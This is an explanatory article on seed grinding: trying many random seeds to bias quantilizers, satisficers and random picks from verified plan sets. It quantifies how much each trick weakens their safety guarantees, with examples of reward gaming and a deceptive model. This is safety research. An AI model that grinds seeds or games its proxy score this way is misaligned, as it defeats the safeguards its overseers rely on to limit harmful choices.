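# Seed grinding in randomized AI selection

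## Randomized selection and the seed behind it

Seed grinding means trying many random seeds and keeping the one that gives the preferred result. A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, the kind of algorithm most computer programs use to get random numbers, and it determines every "random" choice that follows. Seed grinding matters for AI safety because some safety proposals would have an AI system, or the people in charge of it, pick at random among good or verified options instead of taking the best one. Such proposals limit how often a harmful option can be picked, provided that nobody rigs the draw.

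### Why one might not want the best option

An AI system that chooses among options needs a score to rank them by, such as expected profit or points in a game. The score is nearly always a proxy that covers only part of what the designers care about. *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The omission does little damage among ordinary trades, which rarely crash markets. The highest-ranked options are more dangerous, because sacrificing whatever the score leaves out is often a way to score extremely well.

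*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several observed cases of this in small systems, which scored well without doing what their designers wanted. A program learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle to hit a single boost and never completed the race. Simulated creatures under evolutionary pressure to move fast grew large legs and fell over. Others got free energy from errors in the simulated physics.

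The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: a measure that people turn into a target stops being a good measure. Taylor's post *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory, which tends to be more useful to its owner when it makes more paperclips but is probably quite bad for the owner when it makes an extremely high number. The harm at the extremes depends on the errors in the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on selecting ever smaller top fractions of options by proxy score. Where extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, further selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common relative to the goal, further selection first stops helping and then lowers the expected true value.

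*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a harsher result. Within its formal model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the designers convey an astronomical number of bits about what they want. The agent would do better to ignore the proxy altogether. The paper also finds that even a crude proxy can raise performance above today's level if the agent is constrained enough. Such results are a reason to stop short of the maximum, and it then matters which option the agent takes instead.

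### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

A maximizer takes the option with the highest score, while a satisficer accepts any option above a threshold. The definition of satisficing does not limit how extreme the accepted option may be. MIRI mentions the objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold.

Taylor's proposal, presented at a workshop in 2016, makes satisficing more exact by adding a base distribution and a random draw. The base distribution covers options judged ordinary enough to be mostly safe, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by the score. With q = 0.1, it selects a random option from the best tenth.

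Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer selects it. The quantilizer ranks the options by score and goes down from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. Every option in that top fraction gets Q(a) = D(a)/q, and every option below it gets Q(a) = 0. If one option straddles the boundary, it gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it turns into a maximizer over the options that the base distribution contains.

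Ranking actions by score makes a quantilizer useful, and drawing them from a base distribution makes it cautious. Suppose a system's goal is to reduce deaths from cancer, and it could do so by spreading another fatal illness that kills people first. A maximizer with a careless score might choose that plan. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however well it scores, because the plan is very rare under a base distribution of human actions. A quantilizer is also unlikely to hand the task to a maximizer, if the base distribution makes that rare.

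### The 1/q guarantee

The guarantee rests on a cap that applies to each option separately:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option a.

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution D. By definition, an option a inside the top fraction has probability D(a)/q, and an option below it has probability zero. If a is on the boundary, the base probabilities from the top of the ranking down to and including a add up to at least q, so after division by q they add up to at least 1. Each option above a already has its full base probability divided by q, so the probability left for a is at most D(a)/q.

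Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, meaning the harm it does that the score leaves out, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(a) then keeps the inequality intact. Adding up over all options gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the expected hidden cost of using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of drawing from the base distribution, so the quantilizer raises the expected hidden cost by a factor of at most 1/q. The inequality holds for every non-negative cost, so it is useful against harms that nobody has thought of.

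Taylor settled on this procedure because the converse also holds. If a procedure gives any option a probability above D(a)/q, a hidden cost that falls on that option alone would break the bound. Any procedure that keeps the bound for every possible hidden cost must therefore keep every option within the cap, and it gets the highest expected score by filling the best options first, as a quantilizer does. A maximizer puts all its probability on one option. If that option had a base probability of one in a billion, its hidden cost counts a billion times more than under the base distribution. Carey points out that in a continuous space, where each single option has probability zero, no bound holds for a maximizer. The same problem applies to methods that pick the one action with the best weighted mix of score and resemblance to human behavior.

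Suppose that 1 in 100,000 plans in the base distribution carries a harm that nobody has noticed and that the score does not account for. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make such plans at most 100 times more likely, so it selects one at most 1 time in 1,000. It reaches that limit if every harmful plan scores in the top 1 percent, perhaps because the harm itself raises the score. If none of them ranks that high, the quantilizer never selects one.

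| q | Largest factor by which an option can become likelier | Highest chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | no limit below certainty |

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the harm. If the harmful plan costs a billion dollars, the expected hidden cost is 10,000 dollars for a draw from the base distribution and up to a million dollars for the quantilizer. The guarantee limits risk only relative to the base distribution and doesn't determine what level of risk is tolerable.

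### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation assumes that hidden cost is never negative, and the bound can fail without that assumption. Suppose half of all plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100, so that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is zero. With q = 0.5, a quantilizer's top half might consist entirely of the costly plans. Its expected hidden cost would then be 100, even though the bound, 1/q times the average, is zero. Taylor recognized this problem and, according to MIRI, showed that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey extended the guarantee to cases where hidden benefits are at most some amount B. If the average hidden cost under the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q + B(1 − q)/q, which is exactly 100 in the example. If hidden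 benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee. Carey shows that plain imitation or plain maximization then offers the better guarantee if hidden costs are limited, and that only imitation offers any guarantee if they are not.

The bound is also useful only if the average hidden cost under the base distribution is small, since the bound is a multiple of that average. Carey interprets this assumption in terms of teaching. A teacher's explicit instructions may leave things out, but the teacher's demonstrations must get those things mostly right.

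Finding a base distribution for which this is true may be the hardest part. A forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a language model on human writing and asking it to continue a description of how a good person would carry out the task. The model might instead continue as someone who only thinks he is good. Lowering q selects less likely outputs, and at some point these could include the writing of a deceptive AI posing as an excellent human biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter replied that this is the wrong comparison, because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a model of human behavior. The commenter seems right about the purpose, but the reply does not resolve the worry about the base distribution, and the same commenter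 considered an unsafe base distribution a more important problem than the filtering.

The factor of 1/q applies to a single selection. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes two selections, and only a particular pair of plans causes harm, that pair can be 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as under two draws from the base distribution. MIRI lists such repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

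### Early experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a true goal and a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, the goal was for a car between two hills to reach the finish quickly, and the proxy was how far right the car was. In Hopper, the goal was for a simulated robot to keep going and move forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, while the true goal also penalized the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. Human players supplied 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Carey trained neural networks to imitate only the runs in the top fraction q by proxy score. Carey then compared them with networks that imitated all the runs and with learning agents that maximized the proxy.

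On the true goal, the quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, and those with larger q did about as well as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though Video Pinball was the one task whose hidden costs met the assumption behind the guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" therefore holds in all three tasks only for the comparison with maximizers. Carey names two likely sources of error. The networks were trained on a sample of runs instead of the full base distribution, and they only approximated Q.

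These results came from small games in 2019 and are best taken as history. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Replying to a reader in Forethought's newsletter, a writer who had made a related proposal called how to actually train a quantilizer an open problem. The mathematics of the draw does not depend on how the quantilizer is trained, and it also applies to simpler arrangements where people or programs produce a list of candidates and something else chooses from it.

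### Drawing from options that have passed a check

One such arrangement starts with verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes designs in which a world model predicts the effects of an AI system's output, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, before the output may take effect. One of its examples is translating a program from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and contain none of certain listed kinds of security flaw. Many translations could meet it, and these form the approved set, the options that have passed the verifier and may be selected. A designer could add a random draw to pick one of them. Because the specification is incomplete, the set can include translations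 with unlisted kinds of flaw. The paper warns that a proxy for harm may track harm in normal situations but stop tracking it under optimization. An honest draw puts no further optimization on the approved set, so a flaw that is rare among the approved options stays equally rare among those the system uses.

### Seeds and pseudorandom generators

All of these draws need random numbers. An ordinary program always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot produce randomness by itself. Programmers instead use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that expands a seed into a long sequence of numbers that looks random.

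A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 this produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on; from the seed 8 it produces 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Real generators use far larger numbers and mix them much more thoroughly, but they too return the same sequence whenever they start from the same seed. This lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly. Running an experiment on several seeds (Carey reports five) also gives some idea of how much of a result is luck.

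Cryptographic generators are also designed so that someone who sees part of the output but does not have the seed cannot feasibly predict the rest. Anyone who has the seed can still run the generator and compute the whole sequence in advance.

In the simplest version of the running example, the base distribution contains 100,000 equally likely plans, exactly one of which is harmful. The quantilizer keeps the best 1,000 and numbers them. The program starts its generator with the seed, reads the first output as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 1,000 and rounds up. If the fraction is 0.41726, it selects plan 418. Once the list of plans, their order, their probabilities and the generator are fixed, the seed alone determines the plan, and anyone who knows the seed and these details can work out the result before the selection takes place. If the program also uses the seed to generate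 the candidates, the seed determines those too.

The seed chooser is whoever sets the seed, whether a person, a committee or another program. A 64-bit seed can take about 1.8 × 10^19 values, and a good generator spreads them almost evenly over the 1,000 plans, so roughly 1.8 × 10^16 seeds lead to each plan. If the harmful plan is in the top 1,000, the figure of 1 in 1,000 is the proportion of seeds that lead to it.

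Any particular seed either leads to the harmful plan or does not. The probability applies to a selection only when the seed comes from a process that the result can't influence, such as dice or electrical noise, and the program uses the seed that came up. Someone who checks where several seeds lead before choosing one is no longer sampling from Q, even though the list, the value of q and the generator are unchanged. The 1/q guarantee describes a distribution, so it protects people only if the plan they get is a single draw from that distribution which nobody chose.

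## How trying many seeds undoes a quantilizer

The 1/q guarantee fails when a seed chooser checks the results of several seeds before picking one. How badly it fails depends mainly on how many seeds the chooser tried.

### What seed grinding is

The word "grinding" comes from blockchains, public ledgers kept by many computers. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, a random draw decides which participant adds the next entries, and participants who hold more of the currency have better chances. *Ouroboros*, a paper on one such protocol, describes how an adversary could simulate the protocol with different sequences of participants until it finds a continuation that favors its own accounts. *Winning the Caucus Race* (2018) discusses the same weakness in a scheme where a participant's seed determines when they may lead. Participants can largely predict from a seed which rounds they will be eligible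 in, so they can try seeds until they find one that makes them eligible unusually often.

In AI selection, seed grinding means making several tries and keeping the seed whose selection one prefers. A try is one seed whose resulting selection the grinder can see or predict, and then keep or discard.

If any of these is missing, each plan keeps its intended probability. With a single seed, there is nothing to choose between. If an official receives 100 seeds in sealed envelopes and picks one without opening any, the pick doesn't depend on which plans the seeds produce, so the probabilities don't change. An official who can compute a seed's result but has to use that seed learns the outcome early and cannot change it.

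In some systems, the grinder may not have time to check every seed. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) models public sources of random numbers that pass each seed through a verifiable delay function, a calculation designed to be slow. A grinder who evaluates G seeds one after another needs G times as long and may miss the deadline, but one with enough machines can evaluate them all at once. The program in the running example has no such delay, so an ordinary computer can check thousands of seeds almost instantly.

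### Why n tries give at most log2(n) bits

Let Q(a) again be the probability that an honest draw selects option a, and let G(a) be the probability that it is selected after someone has ground the seed. A grinder can keep option a only if it comes up at least once in the n tries. It comes up on any one try with probability Q(a), and the chance that it comes up at least once is no greater than the sum of those n probabilities. Therefore

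G(a) ≤ n × Q(a) for every option a.

This holds whatever the grinder wants, even if they change their mind halfway through, stop early or have no consistent preferences. The tries need not be independent, as long as each seed taken alone gives an honest draw. The same argument works for a group of options, such as all the harmful ones. Bits of selection are the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a choice can raise an outcome's probability above its probability in an honest draw, so n tries give at most log2(n) bits.

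For a grinder with a definite ranking and independent tries, one can work out the whole distribution. Let F(a) be the probability that an honest draw gives an option the grinder likes no better than a. The best of n tries is no better than a only if all n are no better than a, which has probability F(a)^n. Suppose that there are so many options that none has a noticeable probability of its own, so that F rises smoothly from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to 1 at the top. The rate at which F^n grows as F grows is then

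n × F^(n−1).

Compared with an honest draw, grinding multiplies the probability of options at that place in the ranking by this factor. At the very top, where F = 1, the factor is n.

With 100 tries, the grinder's favorite options become 100 times as likely, but only about the top 4.5 percent of its ranking becomes more likely at all. An option that the grinder prefers to 99 percent of the others becomes about 37 times as likely. One that it prefers to only 95 percent becomes about 0.6 times as likely, and an option in the middle of the ranking is almost never chosen.

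Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use the same density for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest reward. A seed grinder does best-of-n sampling with a private reward. The size of that reward doesn't matter, since F depends only on the order of the options. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which uses this factor to weight training examples, also notes that it depends on an answer's relative rank, not its absolute probability. A grinder with a mild preference who always acts on it therefore distorts the draw as much as one with a lot at stake.

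Real lists are finite, and F then jumps at each option. If F⁻(a) is the probability of drawing something the grinder likes strictly less than a, the exact result is

G(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n,

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove for the case without ties. *BOND* (2024) rewrites this as the honest probability multiplied by two terms. One is F(a)^(n−1), which shrinks quickly for options low in the ranking. The other lies between 1 and n, and it equals n when the options form a continuum.

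### The running example after 100 and 1,000 tries

In the running example, the quantilizer draws from 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which is harmful. If the grinder ranks the harmful plan first, then F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.999, and the program selects that plan with probability 1 − 0.999^n after n tries. An honest draw selects it 0.1 percent of the time. Grinding raises the probability to 1.0 percent after 10 tries, 9.5 percent after 100 and 63 percent after 1,000.

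These are upper limits, because they assume that the grinder wants the harmful plan most. A grinder who ranks it second ends up with it 23 percent of the time after 1,000 tries, and one who ranks it in the middle almost never does. A grinder who recognizes the harm and wants to avoid it makes the selection safer than an honest draw would. But safety under grinding depends on what the grinder wants, whereas the original guarantee required no assumption about anyone's wishes.

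One hundred tries raise the probability by a factor of 95 instead of 100, because the harmful plan sometimes comes up more than once and the repeats add nothing. Repeats become more common with more tries, so 1,000 tries give a factor of only 632, or 9.3 bits. The factor cannot exceed 1,000, because at that point the plan is certain. In general, the gain for an option a cannot exceed log2(1/Q(a)) bits, which is about 10 bits here.

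A grinder who stops as soon as the harmful plan appears needs 1,000 tries on average. *Winning the Caucus Race* likewise states that if a suitable seed has probability α, a grinder can expect to need 1/α trials. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives n > 1/P as the condition for drawing an outcome of probability P with high probability, but a grinder who makes only slightly more than 1/P tries still fails more than a third of the time. The grinder needs about 4,600 tries to get the harmful plan with 99 percent probability.

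### Two other measures: rank and divergence

Writers on best-of-n sampling also measure selection in other ways, which give different numbers for the same n. One is the average place of the selected option in the grinder's ranking. The average of F for the best of n independent draws is n/(n+1), so on average the selected option is at the boundary of the top 1/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues explain this intuitively by imagining n + 1 honest draws, with n given to the grinder and one to a rival. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the grinder holds the best one with probability n/(n+1). Ties can only lower this figure.

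Rank is easy to picture but awkward to convert into bits. A single honest draw is on average at the boundary of the top half, so log₂(n + 1) would equal one bit even with no grinding.

The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AI researchers commonly use to describe how far a modified language model has drifted from the original. To compute it here, take the factor G(a)/Q(a) by which grinding changed an option's probability, take the logarithm of that factor, and average it over the options that the ground selection picks:

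D(G‖Q) = Σ G(a) × ln(G(a)/Q(a)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the smooth case the factor is n × F^(n−1), and its logarithm is ln n + (n−1) × ln F. For the best of n draws, ln F averages −1/n, since the integral of ln u × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1 has that value. The divergence is therefore

ln n − (n−1)/n nats.

The term ln n is log2(n) converted from bits to nats. The subtraction is needed because the grinder usually gets a result slightly below the top of the ranking, where the factor is smaller than n. For large n, the subtracted amount approaches one nat, or 1.44 bits.

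| Tries | Largest factor by which an option can become likelier | That factor in bits | Divergence in bits | Average place in the grinder's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.28 | top 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | top 9.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | top 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | top 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 18.5 | top 0.0001% |

The table assumes that every option is much rarer than one in n. The third column grows by one bit each time the number of tries doubles, so the first ten bits take about 1,000 tries and the next ten take about a million.

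The divergence formula is exact when the options form a continuum without ties, the case Gui and colleagues analyze. Several earlier papers on language models called it exact without that condition. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. If no single option has a probability above δ, the true value is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats lower. This limit is tight only when n²δ is much less than 1, or roughly when the grinder is unlikely to draw the same option twice.

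Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin. A grinder can toss it any number of times to get heads, but heads can become at most twice as likely as before, so the true divergence never exceeds one bit. The formula's value grows without limit. The same happens with the 1,000 equally likely plans, where the divergence after a million tries is 10.0 bits but the formula gives 18.5. The gap also appeared when they ran a language model, Gemma 9B, on prompts with few plausible answers. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula already overstated the divergence at about 20 draws.

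For a safety guarantee, the largest factor is a better measure than the divergence, which is an average and can hide a large change in something rare. Suppose a procedure raises the probability of a disastrous plan from one in a million to one in 1,000 and lowers the probability of everything else very slightly. The plan is now 1,000 times as likely, which is 10 bits, but the divergence is less than a hundredth of a bit. Gui and colleagues make the related point that several language-model policies with the same divergence may behave in radically different ways.

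### Grinding on top of quantilization

A quantilizer performs some selection of its own before anyone touches the seed. Its cap of 1/q over the base distribution D amounts to log2(1/q) bits, and grinding multiplies that cap by at most n:

G(a) ≤ n × Q(a) ≤ (n/q) × D(a).

Because the factors multiply, the bits add up to log2(1/q) + log2(n). With q = 0.01 and 100 tries, each term is about 6.6 bits and the total is about 13.3, so an option can become 10,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. The bound on hidden cost rises from 1/q to n/q times the base distribution's average. If the harmful plan costs a billion dollars, 100 tries by someone who wants it raise the expected hidden cost from $1 million under an honest quantilizer to $95 million.

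Trying n seeds on a quantilizer with fraction q gives the same cap, n/q, as setting the fraction to q/n. Grinding a 0.01-quantilizer 100 times therefore weakens the guarantee as much as replacing it with a 0.0001-quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares choosing a quantilizer's acceptable risk level to turning a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A seed grinder in effect turns the knob from q to q/n while the official setting stays at q.

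Lowering q to 0.0001 and trying 100 seeds on a 0.01-quantilizer have the same worst case but select different plans. In the example with 100,000 plans, the 0.0001-quantilizer draws evenly from the ten with the highest official scores. A grinder using the 0.01-quantilizer still draws from the best 1,000, then chooses among the draws by private preference. If the harmful plan ranks 900th by official score, the 0.0001-quantilizer never selects it, but a grinder who wants it has a 9.5 percent chance of getting it in 100 tries, up from 0.1 percent in one.

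Even a grinder who ranks plans by the official score gets a different distribution from that of a 0.0001-quantilizer. After 100 tries, the selected plan is in the official top ten about 63 percent of the time. Its average place is about 10th, compared with between 5th and 6th for the quantilizer. Someone who only wants higher scores at a given level of risk would therefore do better to lower q openly. Seed grinding is most useful to someone who ranks plans differently from the official score.

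Seed grinding also makes the worst case more likely. An honest quantilizer reaches its limit of 1/q only if harmful plans happen to score well. Grinding can add the extra factor of n without that coincidence if the grinder is looking for a harmful plan, or for a private benefit that usually comes with harm.

Drawing many options and keeping one can be legitimate. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling N actions from a model one considers safe and taking the best, as a simple way to build something almost as good as a quantilizer. This makes any action at most N times as likely as it is under the model, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The designers know N and can account for it in their stated guarantee. If a seed grinder then runs the whole procedure on n seeds, the true cap is n × N, and the stated guarantee is too optimistic by a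 factor of n.

When a quantilizer makes repeated selections, the effect of grinding depends on whether each selection has its own seed. In the earlier example of two plans that are harmful only together, the limit for two honest selections was a factor of 10,000. If one seed fixes both selections, 100 tries raise that limit to at most a million. If the grinder can make 100 tries for each selection separately, the limit is 100 million.

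### A quantilizer compared with an optimizer that has few bits

Picking one seed out of 128 also conveys 7 bits of information, since it takes 7 binary digits to name the seed. In a 2021 forum post, a critic used a similar correspondence to argue that quantilizers fail as a safety measure. The critic compared a quantilizer with a perfect optimizer that takes the best strategy it can write down in b bits. According to the critic, the two perform about equally well on any goal when b = log2(1/q), give or take a constant number of bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then be roughly as capable as an optimizer that can output about 7 bits. The critic saw this as no improvement on controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, which people at MIRI had already considered and generally found unsatisfactory.

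To show that the quantilizer does at least as well, suppose the base distribution consists of random binary strings that a machine reads as instructions. The best strategy that fits in b bits appears at the start of about one string in 2^b. If the machine ignores the bits that follow, all these strings carry out that strategy, so it makes up about 2^−b of the base distribution. A quantilizer whose q is no larger than that fraction selects only options that score at least as well as that strategy.

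The critic used a pseudorandom sequence to show that the optimizer does at least as well. A fixed generator produces strategies s0, s1, s2, ..., which are fair samples from the base distribution. On average, one in every 1/q of them belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction. The optimizer can give the position of the first one that qualifies, with a short instruction to run the generator up to that position, instead of writing out the strategy in full. With q = 0.01, the first qualifying strategy is among the first 500 with a probability of 99.3 percent. Nine bits are enough to write any position in that range, about two more than log2(100). If some other message would lead to a better result, the optimizer can send that instead.

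Beirami and colleagues analyze the search step under the name rewind-and-repeat. A program draws answers from a language model until one reaches a threshold reward, then accepts it. If a single draw meets the threshold with probability w, the program needs 1/w draws on average. Each acceptable answer becomes exactly 1/w times as likely as it was under the model, and the rest become impossible. When the threshold marks off exactly the top fraction q, this is the distribution of a quantilizer with q = w. Its divergence from the model is ln(1/w) nats, so for q = 0.01 the divergence and the logarithm of the largest factor are both 6.6 bits. They are equal because the probability of every answer the quantilizer can select rises by the same factor.

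The pseudorandom step applies almost unchanged to seed grinding. A seed corresponds to a position in the sequence, and someone who may choose among n seeds is an optimizer with n possible messages. That person needs no extra bits to describe the generator, because the selection program already contains it. A commenter on the critic's argument gave an example in which the bits are a seed. People steer a robot by remote control to make coffee and succeed about half the time. Engineers then train the robot as a 25 percent quantilizer of what those people do. The commenter called this technically equivalent to an imitator of humans combined with a superintelligence that can output only 2 bits, which serve as the imitator's random seed, but said the two descriptions suggest different internal workings, which might carry different risks.

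The claim that the quantilizer keeps up with the optimizer is less secure, because it depends on the base distribution. When a reader asked about this, the critic replied that a b-bit strategy only has to appear in about one of every 2^b random strategies. That is plausible for random computer instructions, but it generally fails for a base distribution of human actions, because a plan can have a very short description and still be something nobody would do. If a b-bit program for taking over other computers has probability zero in the base distribution, a quantilizer won't select it at any value of q, although the optimizer can output it.

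The comparison also covers only performance on the stated goal, not hidden costs. If an optimizer's b bits can only pick one of 2^b honest draws from the base distribution, no option becomes more than 2^b times as likely as before, so the expected hidden cost is limited just as a quantilizer's is. An optimizer that may send any b-bit message has no such limit, because its messages need not correspond to ordinary behavior. Seven bits that pick one of 128 ordinary plans are much less dangerous than seven bits that can start any of 128 computer viruses. The argument is a good reason to measure a seed chooser's tries and a quantilizer's selectivity in the same unit, but it does not establish that quantilizers fail, because the danger of a given number of bits depends on what they can select.

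### The limit set by the length of the seed

A seed of s bits has 2^s possible values, so a grinder can try at most 2^s different seeds and gain at most s bits. The same limit follows from probabilities. Under an honest choice among all the seeds, any option that can come up has a probability of at least 1 in 2^s, and grinding can raise that to at most 1, which is an increase by a factor of at most 2^s.

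This limit gives no practical protection for seeds of ordinary length. A 64-bit seed allows up to 64 bits of selection in principle, but checking all the seeds at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years. The grinder in the example doesn't need to, because the harmful plan is one of 1,000. Making it certain takes only 10 bits of selection, and a few thousand seeds are normally enough to find it.

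A very short seed would limit grinding. A 3-bit seed has only eight possible values, so a grinder who checks them all can make a plan at most eight times as likely as an honest choice of seed would. If nobody arranged the list or the generator with the results in mind, the probability that any of the eight seeds selects the harmful plan is only about 0.8 percent. But at most eight of the 1,000 plans can then be selected, and if the harmful plan is one of them, even an honest choice of seed selects it at least one time in eight.

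## Trying many seeds when any acceptable option will do

A satisficer treats every option above its threshold as equally good, so it needs some other way to choose among them, such as picking at random. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) consider random choice a useful safety measure in itself, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

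That argument depends on the draw ignoring whatever makes an option special. A seed grinder uses a private ranking to choose among the approved options, which the official score doesn't distinguish. Since every approved option counts as a full success, the grinder loses nothing by the official standard.

### A uniform pick from an approved set

Suppose a verifier has approved 1,000 plans and a program picks one uniformly at random. Five of the plans are harmful in a way the specification missed. An honest pick is harmful 0.5 percent of the time. A grinder who will accept any of the five and tries n seeds finds one with probability 1 − 0.995^n, which is 4.9 percent for 10 seeds, 39 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 1,000.

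A grinder needs 139 tries for an even chance of getting one of the five plans. Getting one particular plan takes about 693, since only one seed in 1,000 leads to it.

A grinder can make a harmful pick more likely without intending the harm or even knowing about it. Suppose that 50 of the plans give work to a supplier the grinder favors, and that four of the five harmful plans are among those 50. A grinder who stops at the first plan that uses the supplier will almost certainly find one within 100 tries. That plan will be harmful about 8 percent of the time, 16 times as often as an honest pick.

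Adding harmless plans to the approved set helps less than it seems to. With 9,000 more, an honest pick is harmful only 0.05 percent of the time, but trying 1,000 seeds brings the chance of finding a harmful plan back to 39 percent. The grinder only has to run a short loop ten times as long to offset the designers' work of finding and verifying ten times as many plans.

A satisficer's threshold also doesn't fix how many options pass. A quantilizer's designers, by contrast, choose q and so know how much likelier any option can become than in the base distribution. If only 20 plans pass the threshold and one of them is harmful, an honest pick is harmful 5 percent of the time, and a grinder who tries 14 seeds has about an even chance of getting the harmful plan.

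### A search that stops at the first acceptable option

Finding every acceptable plan may take too much computation. A program can instead go through the candidates in a random order determined by the seed, check each one and stop at the first that passes.

Suppose there are 100,000 candidates, of which the same 1,000 would pass. In a properly shuffled list, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to come before all the others, so taking the first candidate that passes is a uniform pick from the approved set. This search checks about 100 candidates on average instead of all 100,000. The probabilities of a harmful pick with and without grinding are both the same as before.

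Grinding can be practical even when the verifier is slow. If each check takes a minute, following 100 seeds to their results takes up to a week, although reusing verdicts on repeated candidates saves time. A grinder who already knows one harmful plan that would pass can work more quickly by looking for a seed that puts this plan first in the list, which doesn't require running the verifier. About one seed in 100,000 does so. That is a hundred times as many seeds as the grinder would need if they already knew every verdict, but finding the first entry of a shuffled list takes almost no time.

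Some searches use the seed only to choose a starting point in a fixed list, then move down the list to the first acceptable plan. These searches do not pick uniformly among acceptable plans, because a plan that follows a long run of unacceptable ones is selected whenever the search starts in that run. If a harmful plan comes after 999 rejected candidates, 1,000 of the 100,000 starting points lead to it. With an honest seed, it is selected 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as the average acceptable plan. A grinder who tries 100 seeds gets it 63 percent of the time. The probability of getting it in n tries is still at most n times the honest probability, but the honest probability now depends on the order of the list as well as on how many plans pass.

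### Agents that aim for a target

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project on aspiration-based agents, which try to hit a target instead of maximizing a score. A satisficer that needs at least three apples may still collect as many as it can. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) describes the simplest version of an aspiration-based agent, which tries to make the expected number of apples equal to the target.

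It does so by drawing between two actions. One has an expected result at or below the target and the other at or above it. If these results are L and H and the target is T, the agent takes the higher action with probability

p = (T − L)/(H − L).

In one example, the agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to a market that sells apples in packs of three. If it plans to buy one pack, it should go to the market with probability 2.5/3, or five times in six.

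A grinder who wants the agent to stay at home succeeds 84 percent of the time with ten tries, up from 17 percent with one. The average then falls to about half an apple. The proof that the agent meets its target no longer applies, because it assumes that the agent takes each action with the calculated probability.

The average is also a poor guide to how bad a single draw can be. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent could hit a target for the global temperature by randomizing between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore have the agent mix less extreme actions, and suggest that it might choose those actions at random too.

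Dima and colleagues extend the method to several measures and give one way to draw the candidates. Each action a gets a penalty C(a), a weighted sum of safety criteria such as how far the action departs from a default policy. The agent draws an action with probability proportional to exp(−βC(a)), where β sets how strongly the penalty counts. They advise against taking the action with the lowest penalty, because doing so could bring back the problems of optimization.

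Penalized actions thus remain possible but rare, and grinding can make them less rare. Since n tries multiply an action's probability by at most n, and

n × exp(−βC) = exp(−β(C − ln(n)/β)),

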